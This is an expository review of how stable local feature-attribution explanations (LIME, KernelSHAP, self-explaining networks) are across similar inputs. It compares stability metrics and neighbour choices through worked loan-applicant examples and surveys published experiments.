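# Stability of local explanations across similar inputs, and how information from the whole dataset can improve it

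## What a local explainer does and what stability asks of it

A local explainer estimates which features of one input drove a machine-learning model's prediction on it. The features may be the words of a document, the columns of a loan application or patches of an image. People use local explainers on models too complex to read directly, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. Many of these methods treat the model as a black box, which means they only feed it inputs and record its outputs. One of the best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) in *Which LIME should I trust?*. Stability requires that similar inputs receive similar explanations when the model and the explainer stay the same.

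*Learning to Explain* (Situ, Zukerman and colleagues, 2021) describes two similar news items on which an explainer was unstable. The first reports that the software company Novell has attacked Microsoft while completing its move to Linux. The second reports that Microsoft is stepping up distribution of a security update for Windows XP. Both contain the words "Microsoft" and "Windows", and a topic classifier built on the language model BERT assigned both to Sci/Tech, with 99% and 98% confidence. Yet the baseline explainer marked "Windows" as important in the first item and "Microsoft" in the second.

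From the two explanations alone, a reader cannot tell whether the classifier relied on different words or the explainer picked differently from the same evidence. A partial test is to remove the marked words and see how far the classifier's confidence falls. Removing the baseline's words lowered it to 14% on the Novell item but only to 66% on the update item, while removing the words marked by L2E, the paper's own method, lowered it to below 1% on both. So the baseline had missed words that the classifier was using, at least for the update item. This is a single pair chosen to illustrate a paper, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

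### Attributions and top-K lists

A feature's attribution is the number an explainer gives it for its contribution to one prediction. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) treats an explanation as a vector of attributions, one for each feature the model uses. A positive attribution means the feature raised the prediction, and a negative one means it lowered it. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

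Few people can use several hundred numbers, so explainers often show only a top-K list, the K features with the largest attributions. Situ and colleagues kept the top 30% of the words in each document. This cutoff affects stability. Suppose "Microsoft" has an attribution of 0.31 and "Windows" 0.30 in one item, and the two values are swapped in the next. The attributions have barely changed, but a top-1 list has changed completely.

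Some explainers select a subset of the input features and, as Situ and colleagues note, give the rest no attribution. A reader then cannot distinguish a word that narrowly missed selection from one that had no effect on the model's output.

### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME represents the Novell item as a list with an entry for each word, 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing, so the original text is all ones. It then makes many perturbed copies. For each copy, it chooses at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.

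LIME sends every copy to the classifier and records the probability of Sci/Tech. Copies close to the original are better evidence about this prediction than near-empty ones, so LIME gives each copy $z$ the weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original text $x$, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.

The last step fits a surrogate, a simple linear model $g$ that imitates the classifier $f$ near this one input. The fit minimises

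$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros for the copy $z$, and it allows at most K words to have a non-zero coefficient. LIME first chooses the K words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then estimates their coefficients by least squares. Those coefficients are the attributions. The procedure for other kinds of data differs mainly in what "missing" means: for images LIME greys out patches, and for tables it substitutes a reference value or a value drawn from a suitable distribution.

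Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. They also described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the distance weights. That was optimistic, since Knab and colleagues, surveying nine years of work on the method, list instability among its five main problems. Ribeiro and colleagues did acknowledge that a sparse linear surrogate may not be faithful where the model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

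### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model, the players are the features. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Add the features one at a time and credit each with the change it causes. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

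$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all $M$ features. Suppose a classifier gives Sci/Tech 20% with neither "Microsoft" nor "Windows" known, 60% with "Microsoft" alone, 70% with "Windows" alone and 90% with both. "Microsoft" adds 40 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30 points. "Windows" adds 50 or 30, which averages to 40. Together they account for the full rise from 20% to 90%.

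The exact sum runs over every subset of features, and 30 features already have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a weighted linear regression much like LIME's gives the same answer. Their method, KernelSHAP, also switches features on and off, queries the model and fits a linear surrogate, but it weights each mask $z$ (a choice of which features to keep) by

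$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features kept. With four features, a mask that keeps one or three of them gets weight 0.25 and a mask that keeps two gets 0.125. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, which forces the attributions to add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. Over all possible masks the regression returns the Shapley values. Over a random sample of masks, which is all that anyone can afford with many features, it returns an estimate.

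KernelSHAP also has to replace the features it removes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that, by default, KernelSHAP takes the replacement values from a fixed reference without regard to the features that remain, which assumes that features are independent. For a loan model, this can mean querying the model about an applicant aged 20 with thirty years of employment.

### What changes and what stays fixed

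Testing stability means keeping the model and the explainer fixed while replacing the input with a neighbour, either a slightly altered copy or a similar case from the dataset. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) call stability "robustness" and add that the change to the input should be too small to affect the prediction much.

Repeatability concerns a single input. Running LIME twice on the Novell item produces two sets of random copies and possibly two different lists. An explainer with no random element is perfectly repeatable but may still be unstable. Poor repeatability also makes an explainer look unstable in any comparison of neighbours, even if the model treats them identically.

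Papers often mix these with the separate question of what happens to an explanation when someone retrains the model or changes its training data. The "stability issue" in the survey by Knab and colleagues covers repeated runs as well as changes to the input, the sampling and the underlying model, and the survey notes that users then cannot know where the variation comes from. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, separates "continuity" for similar inputs from "consistency" for identical ones, but its definition of consistency also requires two models with the same outputs on all inputs to have the same explanations.

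*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a later review, omits that requirement because different models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning. The disagreement over the requirement matters less than it seems for a black-box explainer. If two models agree on every input, they return the same number for every query, so their explanations can differ only by sampling noise. Retrained models seldom agree that completely, and when they don't, a changed explanation may be correct.

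| What changes | What stays fixed | Term | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input, to a neighbour | Model and explainer | Stability | Continuity (*Unifying VXAI*); robustness (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola) |
| The explainer's random draws | Model and input | Repeatability | Consistency (*Unifying VXAI*) |
| The model or its training data | Explainer and input | Robustness to model changes | Part of "stability" (Knab and colleagues) |

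Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" in yet another sense. They require that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

### Why separate fits can disagree

LIME and KernelSHAP are per-instance explainers, which means they solve a new problem for every input. When a user moves from the Novell item to the update item, LIME starts again with new copies, new queries and a new surrogate. The two fits share only the classifier, the settings and any reference values used for missing features. If the classifier responds in nearly the same way to both items and the fits are accurate, the attributions should still be similar.

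But each fit rests on a random sample, and the K-word limit turns small differences into different lists. When either of two words is enough to secure a prediction, their attributions may be almost level, and an accident of sampling can decide which one appears. Nothing in LIME's loss function penalises choosing "Windows" for one item and "Microsoft" for the next. (The classifier may of course have relied on different words, in which case the explanations ought to differ.)

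Global information is anything an explainer learns from inputs other than the one it is explaining, and it could connect the explanations of similar inputs. A trained explainer is a single network, fitted on many inputs, that outputs the explanation of a new input in one pass. L2E, for example, learns to imitate an existing explainer such as LIME. Because the same weights produce every explanation, a pattern learned from one item about Microsoft can carry over to another.

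A prior keeps the per-instance fit but pulls it towards an expectation drawn from the whole dataset, such as each feature's usual contribution, so that a few noisy queries cannot move an attribution far. Alternatively, the explainer can use real neighbouring examples, so that two similar inputs share part of their evidence. All of these methods can make explanations more similar even when the model behaves differently on the inputs. In the extreme case, an explainer that returned the same list for every input would be perfectly stable but useless.

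### Reasons for wanting stability

A bank's model might refuse loans to two people with nearly identical finances. One is told that income was the main reason, and the other is told it was length of employment. They will probably take different steps, and if the model weighs these features alike in both cases, at least one of them has been poorly advised. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* that SHAP and LIME are increasingly used in high-stakes business settings, and they consider the stability of the explanations there still unquantified.

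People also apply explanations to new cases. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, give the example of someone who likes a blue Fiat 500 because it is small and later likes a blue Mini because it is blue. There may be a good reason for the switch, but the first explanation would not have led a listener to expect the second. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) counts an explanation as successful if the understanding of the system it gives the user still holds in further cases. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue similarly that an explanation valid around a point should stay roughly constant there, since otherwise nobody can use it to predict the model's behavior nearby.

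Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give this argument a mathematical form. They take all the functions in a class that match the model's prediction at one point, then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation there. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, which roughly means it is less able to fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient at a single point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and a SHAP explanation is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

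Explanations can become informative if the model is known to be simple, or if someone attests that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the point. The usual stability tests can't guarantee the second condition, because finding similar explanations for a few neighbours is only evidence for it.

The last reason is trust, though the evidence for it is thinner. *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (2022) warns that inconsistent explanations may lead users to expect the wrong behaviour or lose confidence in the system. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis, found educators less forgiving of inconsistency in AI systems than in human teaching assistants, but it studied inconsistency between runs, explainers and courses rather than between similar inputs.

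Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, directly tested explanations of similar inputs. Thirty participants, recruited through the researchers' social networks, saw a student's record, a model's prediction of the student's grade and a LIME explanation. The researchers then changed the record slightly, twice, and participants made a prediction for the new version. In one condition the feature weights shifted a little with each change, and in the other they changed a lot. The researchers edited the weights by hand in both conditions.

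Self-reported trust did not differ between the conditions. The share of appropriate decisions was significantly higher with stable explanations (t = 3.842). Wang and colleagues count this share as behavioural trust, but it looks more like a measure of how well people could use the explanations. The result therefore arguably supports the point about applying explanations to new cases more than the point about trust. In another part of the study, participants showed no more trust in explanations that matched the model's true feature importances than in ones altered to contradict them. If that holds more widely, users will not notice when a stable explanation is wrong.

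## Measuring how much explanations differ between similar inputs

To measure stability, a tester has to decide which inputs count as neighbours, how to score the difference between two explanations, and whether to report the worst score or the average. Published studies make these choices differently, so the explanations for the same two loan applicants can pass one test and fail another, even with the same model and explainer.

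### Choosing the neighbours

*Unifying VXAI* groups 19 papers under a single metric for explanations of neighbouring inputs and notes that they differ mainly in how they define similarity. Many of them create neighbours by adding a little random noise to the original input. This method can produce any number of neighbours at any distance, and it suits continuous features such as the brightness of a pixel. It works badly for categorical features such as marital status, which cannot change by a small amount. Noise may also produce combinations of values that never occur in practice, so the result may reveal little about how stable explanations are for the people the model will score.

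The alternative is to look for neighbours in the dataset. These are real cases, but their number is limited, and explanations may vary erratically for inputs between them without affecting the result. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who proposed both versions of one score, call the dataset version weaker but recommend it for discrete features.

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of neighbourhood. A perturbation neighbourhood is the set of altered copies of an input to which LIME fits its surrogate. An exemplar neighbourhood is the set of dataset examples closest to the input, which the paper uses to test stability.

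Some tests alter the input more heavily. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, add noise and also replace randomly chosen features with a baseline value such as the feature's mean. This can be a large change, such as giving a rich applicant an average income, so a poor score may reflect the size of the change. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) builds its neighbours from templates. Each test case has five short texts that use the same word in similar restaurant-review contexts, and the score is the spread of that word's attributions. The model's predictions barely varied within a case, so differences in attribution are less likely to come from differences in prediction. But the score covers only that one word, and real reviews are less alike than sentences from a template.

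When neighbours come from the dataset, the tester must also choose between a fixed radius and the nearest k. With a fixed radius, isolated inputs may have no neighbours and so get no score, although an explainer may well be least reliable there. If each category is coded as 0 or 1, a radius of 0.1 also admits only people who match on every category, because differing in one puts two people at least 1 apart. Taking the nearest k gives every input a score, but in a sparse region the tenth-nearest case may not be similar at all, and a justified difference in its explanation will count as instability. Publishing the distances along with the scores would let readers spot this.

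Many tests compare an input only with neighbours that the model assigns to the same class. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses this condition and adds it to the 2018 score of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. The original formula doesn't include it, so two papers that cite the same score may have computed different things. The condition excludes pairs on opposite sides of the decision boundary, where there is good reason for explanations to differ. Those are also the pairs that a refused applicant is most likely to ask about. A shared class is also weak evidence that the model behaves similarly on two inputs, since it may approve one applicant with a probability of 51% and another with 99%. Some metrics therefore require similar logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities.

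The last part of the choice is how to measure distance. With raw features, changing the units can change which inputs are neighbours. For text, the usual options are the distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model assigns to a text to represent its meaning) and the number of shared words. "A dull, lifeless film" and "tedious and badly acted" are close in meaning but share no content words, so no explainer can mark the same words in both. "Worth seeing" and "not worth seeing" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) selects some neighbours using each measure.

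Images pose a related problem because LIME divides each one into its own patches, so patch 7 of one photograph has no counterpart in the next. For this reason, Dhurandhar and colleagues report no neighbour scores for ordinary LIME on their image and review datasets. An online catalogue of such metrics, hosted by the German AI research centre DFKI, lists a partial remedy: comparing only the features that a perturbation left unchanged. It also lists a variant that compares nearby inputs with distant ones, which would detect an explainer that gives every input the same explanation.

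### Scoring the difference between two explanations

Suppose a bank's model uses income and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Applicant A is $x = (0.50, 0.20)$ and applicant B is $x' = (0.52, 0.21)$. The model approves both. The explainer returns $e(x) = (0.60, -0.10)$ for A, so income counted strongly towards approval and debt slightly against it. For B it returns $e(x') = (0.30, 0.25)$, so debt apparently counted towards approval.

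The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divides the distance between two explanations by the distance between the inputs, and takes the largest ratio found near $x_i$:

$$\hat L(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\|e(x_i) - e(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}.$$

The ball $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ contains every possible input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x_i$. The finite-sample form keeps the ratio but takes the maximum over the members of a dataset $X$ that lie within the same distance:

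$$\tilde L_X(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in X,\; 0 < \|x_i - x_j\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|e(x_i) - e(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}.$$

A and B are 0.0224 apart and their explanations are 0.461 apart, so the ratio of explanation distance to input distance is about 20.6. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a stricter version of this idea as an axiom, which requires one finite constant to bound the ratio for every pair of inputs, however distant. This is stronger than continuity, which only rules out jumps, and raw gradients satisfy neither condition in practice.

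The ratio depends on the units. If the bank measured both features from 0 to 10, Shapley values would not change, but the ratio would fall to 2.06.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|e(y) - e(x)\|.$$

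The practical reason for using max-sensitivity is that the Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit in the many neural networks that use ReLU units. These units output zero until their input becomes positive, and the gradient jumps at the point where a unit switches on. Two inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close while their gradients stay a fixed distance apart. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do, and it never exceeds $r$ times the Lipschitz ratio for the same neighbourhood, where $r$ is the radius. Its drawback is that a change in the explanation counts the same whether the neighbour is at the edge of the radius or right beside the input.

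If B is A's only neighbour, the max-sensitivity is 0.46. In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues first scaled each explanation to length 1, so that large attributions alone would not make an explainer look unstable. Scaling raises the score for A and B to 0.83, because B's explanation is shorter than A's and scaling magnifies the difference in debt.

Agarwal and colleagues deal with the scale of explanations by using percentage changes. Let $\Delta_e = \left\|\frac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|_p$, where the division is feature by feature. Relative input stability is

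$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_e}{\max\!\left(\left\|\frac{x - x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)},$$

where $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the maximum covers neighbours with the same predicted class. They also argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does, so they define two scores that replace the input distance with a measure of that behaviour. Relative representation stability uses the model's internal activations $a(x)$, and relative output stability uses its logits $o(x)$:

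$$\mathrm{RRS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_e}{\max\!\left(\left\|\frac{a(x) - a(x')}{a(x)}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}, \qquad \mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_e}{\max\!\left(\|o(x) - o(x')\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}.$$

Higher values mean less stability, despite the names. Someone with only black-box access cannot compute the representation score.

A's income attribution changes by 50% and the debt attribution by 350%, while the inputs change by 4% and 5%. With Euclidean norms, that gives a relative input score of about 55. Nearly all of it comes from debt, whose original attribution was small. If that attribution had been −0.01 instead of −0.10, the score would have been about 406. If it had been exactly zero, as it is for every word that LIME leaves out of its list, the formula as written would be undefined. The score also depends on which applicant comes first, and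 is about 28 when starting from B.

The output score is lower when the model's logits for the two applicants differ more. If the logits for A and B were 1.0 and 1.1, the score would be about 35. If they were 1.0 and 2.0, it would be about 3.5.

For explanations that consist of a short list, the usual score is top-K overlap. If $A_K$ and $B_K$ are the two lists,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A_K \cap B_K|}{|A_K \cup B_K|}.$$

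Income has the largest attribution in absolute terms for both applicants, so their top-1 overlap is 1. Overlap falls faster than the fraction of shared features. Two top-10 lists that share nine features score 0.82, and two that share five score 0.33.

Overlap also ignores order. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), a study of explanations for whole datasets, adds an average overlap that rewards agreement near the top. If the two top-$d$ lists share $s_d$ features, it equals

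$$\frac{1}{K}\left(s_1 + \frac{s_2}{2} + \dots + \frac{s_K}{K}\right).$$

If one explanation ranks income, debt and age, and another ranks age, income and debt, the top-3 overlap is 1 and the average overlap is 0.5.

Correlated features cause a different problem, since an explainer may swap one for its near-duplicate. *MCIR* (2026) scores the overlap between top-30 feature lists both by exact features and by groups of correlated features. It measures agreement under subsampling of the data rather than between neighbouring inputs, but the same problem arises. On a 20% subsample, the paper's own method scored lower than its rival PCIR on exact overlap (0.585 against 0.673) but higher on group overlap (0.641 against 0.617). Group overlap can also hide a real change, however, because correlated features need not play the same role in the model.

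Coefficient inconsistency, which Dhurandhar and colleagues use, adds up the absolute changes in all attributions and averages the total over neighbours and test inputs:

$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{1}{|\mathcal N_x|} \sum_{x' \in \mathcal N_x} \|e(x) - e(x')\|_1.$$

$D$ is the test set and $\mathcal N_x$ is the set of neighbours of $x$. The L1 difference for A and B is 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65.

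The same paper introduces unidirectionality, which looks only at signs. Given $m$ explanations of $d$ features, where $w_j^{(i)}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ in explanation $j$,

$$\Upsilon = \frac{1}{md} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left| \sum_{j=1}^{m} \operatorname{sgn}\big(w_j^{(i)}\big) \right|.$$

The sign-consistency score is 1 if every feature keeps the same sign across all the explanations. Consistent signs matter for practical advice, because it makes little sense to tell one applicant to raise their salary and a nearly identical applicant to lower theirs. Explanations A and B agree on the sign of income and disagree on the sign of debt, so they score 0.5. Random signs would also average 0.5 with two explanations, but about 0.25 with ten.

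*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) averages the cosine similarity of SHAP explanations over pairs of similar inputs. This measures whether the explanations point in the same direction and ignores their size. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) divide each explanation by the sum of its absolute attributions and average $1/(1 + \text{distance})$ over the perturbed copies. The lowest possible score is one third, because two explanations scaled this way can't be more than 2 apart, but Popoola and Sheppard describe highly inconsistent explanations as approaching zero.

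| Score | Applicants A and B | Range | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 20.6 | 0 upwards | Lower |
| Max-sensitivity, explanations scaled to length 1 | 0.83 | 0 to 2 | Lower |
| Relative input stability | 55 | 0 upwards | Lower |
| Coefficient inconsistency (L1 difference) | 0.65 | 0 upwards | Lower |
| Unidirectionality (sign agreement) | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Higher |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 or 1 | Higher |
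| Cosine similarity | 0.65 | −1 to 1 | Higher |
| Inverse distance (Popoola and Sheppard) | 0.60 | 1/3 to 1 | Higher |

The right score depends on how people will use the explanation. If the bank tells applicants only the main reason for a decision, top-1 overlap is the relevant test, and the explainer passes it. If the bank also tells them whether to reduce their debt, the explainer fails, because A and B would receive opposite advice.

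Measures can also disagree on whole datasets. Dhurandhar and colleagues compared LIME on the Iris flower data with two variants that use more realistic neighbours. MeLIME generates these neighbours, and MAPLE selects them from the training examples. LIME had the worst coefficient inconsistency (0.319, against 0.219 for MeLIME and 0.261 for MAPLE), although the error margins overlap. But it had the best sign agreement (0.646, against 0.629 for MeLIME and 0.458 for MAPLE), and its lead over MAPLE is well outside the margins.

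### Worst case or average

The Lipschitz ratio, max-sensitivity and the relative scores all take a maximum over neighbours. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, sets the 2018 score beside a later alternative that replaces the maximum with an integral over the neighbourhood:

$$\mathrm{Stability}_{\mathrm{avg}}(x) = \int_{B_\epsilon(x)} \|e(x) - e(z)\|_p \, dz.$$

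Suppose an applicant has 50 neighbours. The explanation changes by 0.02 for 49 of them and by 0.46 for the other, so the maximum change is 0.46 and the average is 0.029. The maximum is more useful to someone worried about manipulation or about a complaint from a single customer, while the average better reflects what a typical user will see.

A maximum is also harder to estimate than an average, which settles down as the sample grows. The maximum can only rise as the tester tries more neighbours, so a study with 50 samples is not comparable to one with 5,000, even if everything else matches. Noise also affects a maximum more, since the search tends to pick out explanations that happened to go wrong. *ABLE* (2025), which introduces a local explainer, tests each input against only one noisy copy. Averaged over many inputs, this can give a fair estimate of typical stability, but it gives almost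 no information about the worst case for any one input.

The tester then has to summarise the results across inputs, and many studies mix the two approaches. Yeh and colleagues took the largest change among 50 random neighbours of each image and averaged it over 50 images. Agarwal and colleagues took the maximum for each input and compared the medians.

Either kind of average can hide a group of people who consistently get worse explanations. Popoola and Sheppard average stability within subgroups, such as Black women, separately for each true outcome. Because estimates from few cases are noisy, they pull the averages of small subgroups towards the overall mean. They then compare subgroups in pairs and give weight only to the pairs that contain the least stable subgroups. They argue that explanations for different people should differ, but that no group should get noisier explanations than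 another.

### The experiments of 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used their score to test seven explainers. LIME, SHAP and occlusion alter the input and query the model. The other four (saliency maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation) use the model's gradients or pass relevance back through its layers.

They began with a two-dimensional toy problem. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network their explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring points. They then trained random forests on standard tabular datasets from the UCI repository and explained a sample of test points from each (200 according to the paper's text, 100 according to a figure caption). They used LIME and SHAP here because these were the only two of the seven methods they could apply without access to the model's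 internals. For each point, they searched within a radius of 0.1 for the neighbour with the largest ratio, using Bayesian optimisation, a search method designed for functions that are slow to evaluate. On the Boston housing data, they found extremely close pairs with considerably different explanations.

For COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants using categorical features, they computed the finite-sample score on about 600 test cases with a logistic regression model.

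The researchers tested all seven explainers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Small perturbations significantly affected every method, especially LIME, which the researchers attributed to its explanations consisting of a few large patches. The search was too slow to run at scale on ImageNet photographs, so they report only examples. In one, the classifier gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for a nearly indistinguishable copy, yet the saliency maps differed remarkably. They concluded that methods that query the model are more prone to instability than those that use gradients.

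The difference in search budgets doesn't explain that ranking. LIME and SHAP are slow, so they got 40 evaluations per point while the others got 200. A shorter search is more likely to miss the neighbour whose explanation differs most, which should have made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they were.

Random sampling is a more serious concern, because dividing by a small distance between inputs magnifies the noise. If two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.1, two inputs that are 0.001 apart will have a ratio of about 100 from noise alone. The gradient methods in the comparison don't have this noise, so some of the gap between them and LIME may come from LIME's poor repeatability, though the published scores don't show how much.

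Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, then tried building stability into the model. A self-explaining network computes its prediction as

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top c(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, c_i(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is a short list of concepts, either the raw features or ones that the network learns, and the coefficients $\theta(x)$ are the explanation. Without further constraints the coefficients could change wildly from one input to the next. During training the researchers therefore add a penalty

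$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_c(x)\big\|,$$

where $J_c$ holds the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. The penalty is zero when the coefficients are exactly the local slopes of the model with respect to its concepts, as they would be in a linear model. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much this matters compared with accuracy.

They measured stability with the same ratio, but with the distance between concepts, $\|c(x_i) - c(x_j)\|_2$, as the denominator. Self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable than the seven explainers. On the UCI and COMPAS data the concepts were the raw features, so the ratios are directly comparable. With learned concepts, as on MNIST, the network can also affect the denominator, so a lower ratio is harder to interpret. The search for the worst neighbour was more stringent for the self-explaining networks,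 because the researchers could follow gradients instead of relying on 40 or 200 evaluations.

The penalty did little harm to accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one, and on other data a mild penalty often raised it. In one COMPAS example, the network trained with the penalty gave consistent explanations for two people who differed only in the variable for race. This method doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing black-box model, but the results show that accurate prediction on these datasets did not require unstable explanations.

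### Measures in studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often use scores with a fixed range. *ABLE* uses top-K overlap. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) combines top-K overlap with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares the order of every pair of features. On synthetic vehicle data, the paper reports an overlap of 1.00 at K = 8, values above 0.8 from K = 10, and 1.0 at K = 20, so the result depends on K, the number of top features compared, even within one dataset.

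The Lipschitz idea is now used mainly in theoretical work. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) bounds the change in an explanation by the product of the model output's sensitivity to the input and the explanation's sensitivity to the output, and proves that no smaller bound holds in general. A large ratio of explanation change to input change can therefore come from the model, the explainer or both.

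For text, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) reports how often a perturbation changes the top-ranked word and how much the top five words overlap before and after it. Its main explainer removes one word at a time and records the effect. Average overlap was 0.62 for BERT and 0.60 for RoBERTa, which are older encoder models that read a whole text at once. For decoder models, the kind behind today's chatbots, it was between 0.85 and 0.89.

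The paper attributes the difference between the two kinds of model to their architecture rather than to the explainer, because BERT was also unstable under LIME. On one dataset of film reviews, BERT's top word changed in 74% of cases with LIME and 59% with the word-removal method, while the top-5 overlaps were close, at 0.513 and 0.549. But this comparison didn't include decoders, so it can't show whether the gap between the two kinds of model would remain under LIME.

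In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) found that the choice of attribution method can change which model has the most stable explanations. They tested three image classifiers on chest X-rays, all of which separated the classes almost perfectly (AUC above 99%). InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, with an overlap of 0.777. Under Grad-CAM++, a closely related method, its score was 17.3% lower and DenseNet201 ranked first. They argue that researchers should either confirm a stability claim with several attribution methods or limit it to the one they used.

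Readers also need to check how each paper defines "stability". In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is stable if the prediction stays the same when more features are added to the selected ones. This definition doesn't involve a neighbouring input or a second explanation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews the Lipschitz and relative scores, but its own measure compares the distributions of attributions over repeated runs.

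### Reading a score by comparison

None of these scores has a set threshold for calling an explanation stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wrote in 2018 that no single value of their ratio is ideal for every purpose, and they used it only to compare methods. The ratio also depends on the scale of the features, so the bank in the example could divide its ratio by ten just by changing that scale. For this reason, a later suggestion mentioned by Agarwal and colleagues, that the ratio should be close to 1, can't apply in general.

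Scores with a fixed range avoid the problem of units, but they can still be hard to compare. If an explainer picks 10 of 20 features at random, two lists will share about five of them and have an overlap of about a third. If it picks 10 of 1,000 words at random, the overlap will be close to zero. An observed overlap of 0.35 is no better than chance in the first case and far better in the second. Scores also depend on the dataset. With the same radius and scaling, KernelSHAP's max-sensitivity in the tests by Yeh and colleagues was 0.35 on MNIST and 0.93 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

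Even scores from one experiment may not be comparable. Agarwal and colleagues tested six explainers and a random one on three tabular datasets, with 100 test points and 50 perturbations of each. The median relative input score was always lower than the representation and output scores. Because the three scores divide by different quantities, this doesn't show that the explanations were more stable with respect to the input. Explainers can still be ranked within each score. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, ranked first on the representation and output scores, ahead of the others by 12.7% on average.

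A useful comparison changes only the explainer. The model, the test inputs, their neighbours, the scaling of attributions, the number of features listed and the number of neighbours tried all stay fixed. The number of features listed needs particular care because it can affect the similarity score. *LEMON* (2021), which explains models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, compared explanations from different random seeds. Its similarity score slightly favoured methods that keep all features over methods that keep only K. SHAP, which keeps all features, was the most stable method in that test.

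Agarwal and colleagues include random attributions as a control, which shows the score an explanation gets when it contains no information. A constant explanation is the opposite control because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, it achieves the best possible max-sensitivity.

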